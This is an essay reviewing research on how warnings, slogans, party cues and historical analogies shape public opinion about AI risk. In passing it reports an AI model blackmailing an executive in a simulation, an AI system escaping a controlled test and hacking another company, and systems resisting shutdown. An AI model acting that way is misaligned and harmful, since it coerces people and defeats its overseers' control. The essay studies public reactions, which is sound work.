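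The 97 people who read about danger changed their minds more. Their packet contained parts of an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on a simulation in which an AI model blackmailed an executive. Afterwards they rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points less favourably on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 and 37, respectively.

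Agreement that humans might lose control of AI fell by 0.14 points in the same group, too little to count as evidence of a change. Even a small fall is odd among people who had read about machines seeking power, but it probably occurred because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after. The earlier statements were easy to accept, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. The later ones were more extreme, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in all five groups, and least among people who had read about danger.

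Comparing the group that read about danger with the other four groups removes the effect of changing the questions. The researchers didn't report this comparison, but their published averages make it possible.

| Opinion | Change, danger readers | Average change, other readers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Safety testing is effective | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
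| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

On this comparison, the danger texts probably did make people more worried about losing control, but the size of the effect is less clear. Agreement fell much further among those who read about recommendation systems than among those who read about large language models. Compared with the large language model group alone, the difference is only 0.21 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.39. Nobody planned the comparison in advance, so the result is not firm, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment with identical questions.

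Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. Their evidence about style is fairly strong because they randomly varied the wording while keeping the content almost the same. Their evidence about substance is weaker. Only 97 people read the danger packet, and the researchers compared these readers' answers with their earlier ones, not with another group's. The packet also differed from the others in nearly everything, including its facts, experts and alarming tone, so any of these could have caused the change.

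The danger texts also contained human terms, because the researchers left the texts unedited. Participants who read them used more human terms when describing a chatbot conversation in their own words than they had before reading. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but their reported Bayes factor of 2.671 is below their threshold for even moderate evidence, so either the number or the description must be wrong.

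King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) also suggests that information can change opinions about AI. In the experiment it describes, more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm. Having an "AI boss" barely affected their views on using AI in government decisions, but factual information about the technology shifted them significantly.

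Wording can change people's choices. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment, describing the same outcomes as deaths rather than lives saved reversed the majority's choice. Hou and colleagues altered how articles described a machine, a subtler change that doesn't alter what readers stand to gain or lose. Heroic or accelerationist wording might have more effect than theirs did, particularly if it changes which outcome people regard as a loss.

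### Messages meant to mobilise people

Campaigners want to know which warnings lead people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction are a poor choice. The paper, mainly from the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, aims to mobilise the public behind rules that would reduce AI risks. The centre's summary, *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, refers to creating "policy demand". Engagious and the FrameWorks Institute also tested messages for advocates, but each started from a different idea of what the public should care about.

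| Research | Purpose | What it measured | Recommended message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Mobilise people to demand AI rules | Which messages people found most and least compelling | Jobs and children |
| Engagious | Build a case for safety guardrails | Reactions during a speech, and discussion | Present harms, then a real incident, then catastrophe |
| FrameWorks Institute | Promote AI that serves the public interest | Understanding of bias, and support for policies | Bias, power and justice |

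Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs was the most compelling theme, children also did very well, and existential risk came last.

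Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the weakest "across all demographics". Individual messages also had a large effect on the scores. One about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the mental health theme's score, which would otherwise have been about average. Each theme had only three messages, so better writing might have improved the result for existential risk too.

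A more basic limit is that the method only ranks messages against one another. Someone who finds all four messages on the screen alarming still has to name one as the least compelling, so a theme can come last and still persuade people. To find out whether a message about extinction has any effect, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that read no message.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction is a hard subject: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. Their evidence fits the last reason best. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well even though they also bring death to mind. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on young people who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.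 Those stories were also about death, but parents could imagine the same thing happening in their own families.

The Engagious tests of July and August 2026 suggest that a catastrophe can become easier to imagine. Engagious showed scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

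For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's system escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that the first groups had regarded as speculation seemed plausible to these participants. The account may have caused this difference, but the second script also acknowledged that the subject sounded like Hollywood and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI dehumanises them. Engagious gives no sample size and doesn't name a client.

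Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script, which makes this one of the few studies to test both sides' arguments on the same kind of audience. Participants doubted the script's promises about longevity, food production and economic growth, and they didn't accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or serve as an endlessly patient tutor. But the researchers who chose these arguments wanted a winning case for guardrails, and a supporter of fast AI development might have written a better script.

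The FrameWorks Institute advises defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, explaining that it isn't conscious, and then discussing bias and injustice. The institute argues that with "existential fears pushed to the background", people can focus on what they can control. In focus groups and interviews, participants who had thought AI might take over seemed reassured to learn that it isn't conscious.

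That reassurance has the same flaw as Andreessen's toaster comparison, since a system doesn't need to be conscious to resist shutdown. Still, the result fits the idea that substance matters more than style. Opinions hardly changed when Hou and colleagues removed human terms without comment, whereas the FrameWorks Institute told people outright that AI isn't conscious.

The FrameWorks Institute also thinks that seeing AI as humanity's opponent can crowd out an understanding of bias. This is a version of the distraction hypothesis, for which Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent support. The institute's survey experiments can't settle the matter, because every message concerned bias and none warned of catastrophe. The experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023, according to the institute's methods supplement, so they began before ChatGPT came out.

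In the experiments, describing AI as an "echo" of society's biases produced no significant increase in agreement that biased generative AI causes harm (1.75% over the control group). Adding that AI is controlled by the powerful raised agreement by 6.5%. People were more receptive when the message identified who was responsible, at least on a question about bias.

### Believing, supporting and acting

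Warnings most clearly affect what people believe. People who read warnings in Hoes and Gilardi's study thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, and those in Hou and colleagues' study trusted safety testing less. In the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares, people also became more confident in their estimates of the risk, especially if they had known little about it. These findings don't show that people would support a particular law or spend time campaigning for one.

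Support for AI rules doesn't seem to require belief in catastrophe. In the first round of Engagious's tests, participants backed all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. A campaigner who only wants safety tests may therefore not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause extinction, although people who think the danger is small might stop supporting the tests once they became expensive.

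Warnings may still add some support for regulation. *Effective AI Outreach*, a forum post by an advocate of warning campaigns, reports that short explanations of AI risk raised concern about AI and support for regulation in a pilot study. This evidence is weak because the study had only 100 participants and the author hoped for this result.

People can even call the danger a priority without giving anything up. Before the Harvard talk, 93% of those surveyed agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement. But few voters in the poll that Jain discussed ranked AI among their most important issues.

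Campaigners care most about whether people act, but this is the outcome researchers have measured least. Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants a petition to sign, but their article reports results only for beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they instead recorded which messages people found compelling. Their focus groups showed why finding a message compelling isn't the same as acting on it. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one to AI as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

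Differences in action are hard to detect partly because few people act. Suppose 1% of those who read about jobs contact their representative, compared with 0.6% of those who read about extinction. By the sample-size formula given earlier, an experiment would need about 7,800 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, which is more than seven times Trippenbach and colleagues' entire sample.

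Average reactions can also hide a committed minority. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community to act, though they regard this community as unusual. A message that doesn't move 98% of people but persuades 2% to spend years campaigning would do badly in their test, yet it might change policy more than a message everybody finds mildly compelling.

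### Whether the results still hold

Much of this research predates the Hugging Face incident and the alarm of September 2026. Hoes and Gilardi collected their data in 2024, and Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test in October 2025.

Public opinion changed less suddenly than the headlines suggested. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 36% in August. If the two samples were of similar size, the three-point difference could easily be due to chance. The change is clearer over a longer period, but mainly among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives.

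Another warning would probably have less effect now than it did in 2024. At the Harvard event, people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk by an average of 12 percentage points, while those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. If Hoes and Gilardi repeated their experiment, many people in the control group would already have seen similar headlines. The measured effect would shrink even if those earlier warnings had worked, because they would have affected both groups. The experiment would therefore underestimate the resistance that someone promoting AI would meet.

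The finding on distraction looks better supported. In the September CBS News survey, concern about jobs remained widespread, and people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that worries about AI tend to go together. Respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll still worried more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

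The low ranking of existential risk is the result most likely to have changed. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that an AI takeover felt unreal because nothing like it had ever happened. The Hugging Face incident was far from a takeover, but it gave campaigners a real case of an AI system escaping its developers' control. Worries about jobs and children may still rank higher, since they haven't gone away. Repeating the test with the original 18 messages, plus one about the incident, would show whether extinction itself puts people off or the earlier messages just lacked an example.

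## Partisanship, messengers and the effects of time

In a survey experiment, everyone in a treatment group reads the message and answers within minutes. In public life, most people never come across a given speech, and those who do may hear a reply the same evening and forget both within a week. Suppose a message moves its readers by 6 points. If it reaches 20% of the public, an opposing message cancels half the effect, and half of what remains fades before the next poll, national opinion moves by:

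6 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 points

An ordinary poll couldn't detect a change this small. A real message might have a much larger effect than this invented one if people hear it often, or from a politician they trust.

### Party cues

Few people have time to study AI policy, so many adopt the views of politicians they already support, or oppose whatever the other side proposes. Political scientists call the signals people take from politicians "party cues". A message can become more persuasive when the leader of a voter's own party repeats it, and lose its effect when an opponent uses the same words. But voters can only follow a cue if they know where their party stands.

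The parties long had no clear positions on AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022 through case studies in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois and a survey of 129 legislators, about 2% of those invited. Supporters of an AI bill could often win votes from both parties by attaching it to an uncontroversial policy area, such as insurance pricing, and keeping it away from disputes over policing and race. According to the paper, a new issue can become partisan through how people define the problem, the remedies they propose, the groups that campaign for those remedies, or the policy area it ends up in.

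Wisconsin voters' opinions of large data centers split by party between October 2025 and February 2026. The share who thought the costs outweighed the benefits rose from 56% to 85% among Democrats, but only from 53% to 55% among Republicans, according to Marquette Law School polls cited in *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026).

Republicans have not followed President Trump on AI safety in the same way. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 73% of Republicans put safety first and 18% put innovation first, compared with 80% and 10% of Democrats. Many Republicans may not know Trump's position. Asked which of the two he prioritized, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure. They could still adopt his view if they learned it, though some might decide he was wrong.

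Left and right differ more on the danger of AI than some coverage implied. The Blaze stressed their agreement in Public First's September poll, where 17% of each thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But adding the "significant" and "moderate" risk answers gives 61% on the right and 72% on the left. That 11-point gap is close to the 14-point gap in support for a pause (44% against 58%), so the disagreement about pausing may come largely from the one about danger.

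Another question in the poll came closer to measuring risk acceptance. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that almost half of Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. Their answers don't show which risks they had in mind, and a person might accept lost jobs but not a chance of extinction.

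Race language may depend less on party cues because politicians in both parties use it. A preregistered experiment in September 2023 tested this on 3,335 Democrats and Republicans. Some read that China was building a world-class military, stealing information and subsidising its companies, and that the risk of conflict was higher than at any time since the Cold War. The researchers randomly attributed this warning to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts, while a control group read nothing.

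The warning raised support for four policies: more military spending, less scientific exchange with China, less trade with China, and financial help for strategic American companies. All 24 estimates, one for each combination of three messengers, two parties and four policies, were positive. Democrats became more hawkish after a warning from Trump, and Republicans did after one from Biden. One strong Democrat wrote that they distrusted the Trump administration but found the report credible.

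Only one of 12 comparisons between the parties' reactions was statistically significant. Biden's warning raised support for restricting scientific exchange more among Democrats than among Republicans, which brought the parties closer because Democrats had started out less supportive. With 12 comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance. The researchers think the messenger mattered little because both parties already agreed that China was a threat. An experiment in 2019 had suggested that a warning from Trump drove the parties further apart.

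The readers wanted tougher policies but did not become significantly more likely to call China a threat, which is the pattern that emphasis framing would produce. The warning mentioned technology but not AI, and readers were not asked about accepting the risk of losing control.

Trump's heroic name for AI, "Super Intelligence", could divide the parties more than talk of China does, because one politician chose and promotes it. Most voters probably couldn't connect accelerationist slogans to either party, so a politician could still adopt them and turn them into a partisan cue.

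### Trust in the speaker

Listeners who can't check a claim often consider what the speaker gains by making it. They find a warning more credible if it costs the speaker money, and they trust praise for a product less when it comes from the seller. People may also take a politician more seriously for departing from the party's usual position, as when a Democrat sounds hawkish.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the developers of AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observed that others had said much the same before without such a response.

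One explanation is that Coxon had given something up. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that Coxon had left after four months, before any Anthropic shares vested, whereas other researchers who quit over safety had presumably kept theirs. But International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) reported that the post drew nearly 76 million views within hours. Most of those readers couldn't have known about the shares, though they could see Coxon had given up a job.

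The sacrifice of resigning didn't convince everyone either. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reported that supporters of fast AI development saw the resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win regulations that favour the biggest companies. Andreessen had made a similar accusation against safety researchers in 2023.

Experiments give only weak evidence that the speaker matters. Engagious found that warnings from AI executives persuaded liberals more than conservatives, but it did not randomly vary who gave the warning, so conservatives may have doubted the claim rather than the speaker. Crediting a message to a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, and the choice of messenger had little effect in the experiment on China.

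If trust does matter, accelerationist and heroic language starts at a disadvantage, because investors and company executives are among its main users. Only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to a Bentley University and Gallup survey reported by Semafor. Generals and intelligence officials, who don't sell AI, can also make the race argument. A researcher could test whether this helps the argument by randomly attributing the same sentence about China to a general, an AI executive or nobody.

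### Opposing messages

People who hear both sides of an argument may end up with the views they started with. Or they may accept only the side they already favoured, in which case a debate drives people who disagree further apart.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested political statements about AI and automation on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, or no statement.

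The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to keep the country at the cutting edge. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Participants could continue only after correctly answering questions about the statement.

The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and invited people to give reasons. They also offered a choice of an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced petition. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows differences from that group in percentage points.

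| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |

The balanced statement's effect on demand for intervention is almost exactly the sum of the other two statements' effects (6.7 − 2.6 = 4.1), as if the opposing arguments added up. This was not the case for job losses, where the other two effects sum to 9.2 points but the balanced statement's effect was 5.5. The balanced text also made its own promises, so reading it was not the same as reading both of the others.

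The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs. The balanced and pessimistic statements made people, mostly those who had been optimistic, mention job losses more often. The statements therefore tended to pull people towards the middle, with exceptions including people over 65, whose choice of petitions became more polarised. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology or country.

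Battiston and colleagues use this to explain why AI had not divided voters as immigration or trade had. Parties look for issues that divide the public in their favour, and a politician who campaigned on AI would mostly have moved people towards a moderate position. Nobody knew who would gain or lose from AI in the long term, so it was hard for politicians to decide which voters to appeal to.

The explanation is incomplete. The fictitious politician had no party, so the experiment left out the party cues that often divide voters. It also dealt with jobs and the economy, and people may react differently when the subject is extinction. According to the abstract, politicizing AI reduces political mobilisation, but the pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. Only about 3% of participants signed a real petition, and the researchers couldn't link those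 signatures to the statements.

The optimistic statement is the closest of the three to accelerationist language, although it didn't call delay morally wrong. It reduced willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 2.3 points but didn't increase signatures for the optimistic one. That may be enough for someone who wants to avoid regulation, since it helps them almost as much when opponents lose interest as when opponents change sides.

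### Fading and repetition

A message that only draws people's attention to a consideration can lose its effect as soon as their attention shifts. The effect of new information may last longer, because people can recall it later.

Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. They found no remaining differences between the groups in demand for intervention (p = 0.80) or in support for any specific policy. By then, about 40% of these participants had read at least one article or blog post about AI or automation. Donald Trump had also won the US election, and Germany's government had collapsed.

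The second survey was too small to prove that the effect had disappeared. If all the groups shrank by the same proportion, it compared about 690 readers of the pessimistic statement with about 870 people in the control group. A comparison of that size would detect a remaining effect of 6.7 points about 80% of the time, but one half as large only about 30% of the time.

Repetition can make up for fading. Suppose the effect of a message halves every two weeks. A 6.7-point change would then fall to 0.4 points in eight weeks. If people heard the message again every two weeks, and each hearing added another 6.7 points, the effect would settle at:

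6.7 / (1 − 0.5) = 13.4 points

The effect would drop to 6.7 points just before each new hearing. Real repetitions probably add less than the first hearing did, and some people get bored or annoyed. But psychologists have found that people tend to judge a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before.

Repetition favours race language over a manifesto that most people would read once, if at all. Politicians have compared AI to a race for years, and each new Chinese model gives them a reason to do it again. Companies can likewise repeat heroic claims at each product launch. No experiment has yet exposed people to any of the three kinds of language repeatedly over months.

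### Messages to politicians

A message can also affect policy by reaching politicians directly. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The control emails only introduced the think tank, while the others either told a story or gave expert information. Half the versions of the story and expert emails stressed economic and international competition, and half stressed ethics.

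One story was about growing competition between the US and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, clicks on the webinar invitation and attendance at the webinar. Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%.

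These are relative increases, so if 3% of offices had responded to the control email, a 34% rise would mean about 4% responded. The ethical and economic versions did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff report that this held in both parties. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond, as were those in legislatures with more staff and resources.

The experiment recorded how legislators reacted before AI became a major political issue, and clicking a link is very different from changing a vote. Still, the experiment found no evidence that competition with China drew more of their attention than an injustice to one man.

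Politicians also take up subjects that the public is already discussing. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4.9 million public tweets tagged #AI with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. The table shows how much the weekly number of congressional tweets on a subject rose above its average when the number of public tweets on that subject rose by one standard deviation, a typical week-to-week variation.

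| Subject | Rise in Congress's tweets | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| International competition | 3.7% | 0.733 |

A second analysis, of whether changes in one group's tweets came before changes in the other's, gave similar results. Congress seemed to follow the public on AI in general and on innovation, but showed no clear sign of doing so on ethics or competition. Meanwhile, the share of Congress's AI tweets about competition grew from almost none to about a quarter. Race language may therefore have spread among politicians without public pressure, perhaps through military and foreign-policy experts.

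Schiff warns that these patterns don't prove causation. A new product could prompt both the public and Congress to tweet about innovation in the same week. People who use the hashtag #AI are also unlikely to represent the public. And Congress sent only 187 tweets about competition in three years, so a real influence could have gone undetected.

### News and opinion in September 2026

The events that Coxon's resignation started make it possible to compare news with slogans. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Within days, the heads of rival AI companies called for slower development, Trump rejected guardrails, and China accused American executives of "fearmongering", according to Hindustan Times.

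The cues voters received did not follow party lines. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had argued against burdening AI companies with European-style rules, said that AI posed a "catastrophic risk", according to International Business Times. Bernie Sanders, on the left, used the moment to call for a ban on superintelligence.

The best before-and-after measure is the Reuters/Ipsos question on AI's effect on society. The share who called the effect negative rose by only three points between August and 20 September. The Straits Times reported that 11% called it positive in September. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* had earlier reported 10%, so the resignation doesn't seem to have turned people who saw AI positively against it.

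Concern about the speed of AI development changed just as little. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, compared with the 63% YouGov had found in July, though the two pollsters asked different questions.

Larger changes came earlier. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited.

| Year | More concerned than excited |
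|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |
| 2026 | 52% |

Almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT's release and the first widely reported warnings of extinction. Over the next three years, accelerationists published manifestos, politicians talked more about beating China and researchers repeated their warnings, yet the figure stayed within two points. Using the new technology may have changed people's minds more than any slogan did. But optimistic and pessimistic messages may also have cancelled each other out, and a question about daily life may not capture changes in views of catastrophic risk.

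Other surveys did find that opinion changed before September. In the Bentley University and Gallup survey, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026. Republicans' trust fell from 41% to 35% over the same period, according to Gallup (2026). Anyone comparing autumn 2026 with autumn 2025 could therefore credit Coxon with a change already under way.

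Polls taken before and after the September events can't show what caused a change, because there was no comparable group of Americans who missed the news. A small rise could have come from Coxon, the executives' calls for a slowdown, the OpenAI hacking incident that summer or the approaching midterm elections. A flat result is just as hard to interpret, since Trump's dismissals might have cancelled the effect of the warnings.

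The polls also cannot cleanly separate news from messages. Most people learned of the resignation, for example, through a post that Coxon had written to persuade them.

A poll already under way when the news broke could measure the post's immediate effect better. People who answered on 7 September should resemble those who answered on 9 September, except that they had not seen the post, so the difference between the two groups would be a fair estimate of that effect. Interviewing the same people again in December would show whether it lasted.

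### Differences between countries

People in different countries hear the same message with very different attitudes to AI. In a 2026 survey of 32 countries, Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Views vary among richer countries, but the six in the September Public First poll gave similar answers, with between 45% and 51% of people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States supporting a pause on more powerful systems. Irtafax reports that party differences were clearer in the United States than elsewhere.

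China is one of the countries most optimistic about AI. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, cite a 2022 Ipsos poll in which 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. In April 2024 they surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities.

| View | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% |
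| China's government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| AI could threaten human extinction | 17% | 64% |
| Developers should pause large AI systems for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI will be safe without US-Chinese cooperation | 26% | 61% |

Most of these students wanted rules even though they liked AI and did not expect it to cause extinction. A heroic message might therefore appeal to people in China without reducing support for regulation. The students' belief in cooperation also conflicts with the idea, common in American rhetoric about an AI race, that nobody in China would want to manage the danger jointly.

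The students are an elite group, however, and their views don't represent the country's. Corvino and Li also caution that people in an authoritarian state may give the answers they think the government wants. The students gave their IDs for the messaging service WeChat to receive payment, and their answers on regulation and cooperation matched official policy.

Differences in opinion between countries don't show that their people respond differently to messages. Battiston and colleagues found similar effects in the United States, Germany and Italy, but all three are Western democracies. To find out whether describing AI development as a race works better in Beijing than in Chicago, researchers would have to give equivalent messages to random groups in both cities and compare how much each message changed opinion.

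## Historical comparisons: the bomb, the missile gap, the Moon race and nuclear power

Speakers who want to persuade the public about AI often compare it to an earlier technology. Energy Secretary Chris Wright placed the Genesis Mission in the tradition of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, while Andreessen drew on the Futurist manifesto. Researchers who fear a catastrophe often cite the treaties that limited nuclear weapons instead. People already know how these episodes turned out, so accepting the comparison gives them a reason to expect a similar outcome for AI.

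### How an analogy carries a conclusion

*Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?* (Boscarino, 2016) quotes the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong's account of reasoning by analogy. If events A and B share feature X, and A also has feature Y, people infer that B probably has Y as well.

President Lyndon Johnson compared Vietnam to Munich in 1938, when Britain and France gave in to Hitler's demand for part of Czechoslovakia and a larger war followed. Johnson saw another aggressor and argued that conciliation would end badly again. Khong found that Munich and the Korean War dominated American officials' thinking about Vietnam in 1965 and predisposed them to intervene.

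Three questions help to test an argument of this kind:

1. Do the important relations match? Two cases can look alike on the surface and still lack whatever produced the outcome.
2. Did the earlier case happen the way the speaker tells it?
3. Where do the cases differ, and would the difference change the outcome?

Johnson was right that the concessions at Munich failed to prevent a war. But Hitler had one of the strongest armies in Europe and wanted to conquer much of the continent, while North Vietnam was a poor country fighting mainly to rule the other half of Vietnam. A concession to North Vietnam was much less likely to lead to a world war.

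Even a close historical parallel is limited evidence, because one case isn't enough to establish what caused the outcome. Any historical event has many features, and the outcome may have depended on one the speaker never mentions.

Politicians seldom check their analogies this carefully. The historian Ernest May found that they tend to rely on the first comparison that comes to mind. They may also decide on a policy first and then look for a precedent, treating history as what the historian John K. Fairbank called a "grabbag".

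Khong thought analogies help people judge what is at stake, how likely a policy is to succeed, whether it is moral and what dangers it carries. Someone who hears "Manhattan Project" may therefore conclude that the enemy is evil, that the country's survival depends on the outcome and that the scientists will succeed, though the speaker has given no evidence for any of this. In the weighted-sum model of attitudes, the comparison can change both how good or bad a consideration seems and how much it counts.

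### The Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret military effort that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts its annual cost at about 0.4% of US gross domestic product, a share that would be $100 billion today.

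The comparison between AI development and the bomb is older than the current rivalry with China. Around 2019 Ron Brachman, who had directed cognitive systems research at the US defence agency DARPA, said it would probably take a Manhattan Project to build an AI system as competent as a three-year-old.

The comparison between AI and the atomic bomb is attractive because both raise the fear that a hostile dictatorship will get a decisive weapon first. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 because German scientists had already split the uranium atom. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists co-written by the researcher Haydn Belfield, argues that this fear was mistaken. Germany decided against a large bomb project in June 1942. Its armaments chief, Albert Speer, and its physicists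 expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons.

That decision came six months before physicists in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, and before the United States had spent most of the money that went into the bomb. Japan and the Soviet Union also had no serious programme during the war, so the Americans had no real competitor. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan in August.

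Belfield and his co-author accept that the scientists were right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. A simple inequality shows why both judgements can hold. If a sprint is sure to succeed in time, a country should start one when:

p × D > C

Here p is the chance that the rival is building the weapon, and D is the harm if only the rival gets it. C is the total downside of the sprint, including the danger of bringing the weapon into the world sooner. Suppose D is 100 and C is 10. If p is 30%, the expected harm from waiting is 30, which is more than C, so the country should sprint. If a spy then reports that the rival has given up and p drops to 2%, the expected harm falls to 2 and the country should stop.

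In this example, a country that sprints without checking whether its rival is racing always loses 10. A country with a perfect spy loses 10 only in the 30% of cases where the rival is racing, an average of 3, so it should be willing to give up as much as 7 to find out. Belfield similarly advises making sure there is an AI race before joining one. The evidence on China's published plans suggests that this is harder to determine than politicians usually admit.

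His claim that the sprint made the world more dangerous is less certain. Without it, the Soviet Union would have had no American secrets to steal and might have needed much longer to build its own bomb. But physicists in several countries understood fission by 1939, and if America had moved more slowly, Stalin might have got the bomb first. Einstein called signing the letter a great mistake, though he added that the danger of a German bomb had given him some justification.

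In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written around 2019, historian of science Joseph Martin and philosopher of science Marta Halina object to the comparison itself. Some of their points are now dated.

| Feature | Manhattan Project | AI in about 2019 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Physicists already understood fission | Researchers had no theory of intelligence | Companies have made much better models without one |
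| Goal | A bomb that works | No agreed test for AGI | Researchers still disagree about what would count |
| Experts | A secret state project brought many of the best together | They worked for many rival companies and universities | A few companies employ many of them, but still compete |
| Money | About $30 billion in today's money | The largest government plans came to nearly $2 billion | The biggest technology companies each spend more than $30 billion a year on data centres |
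| Urgency | Fear of Nazi Germany | No threat of that scale | Politicians describe China as one |

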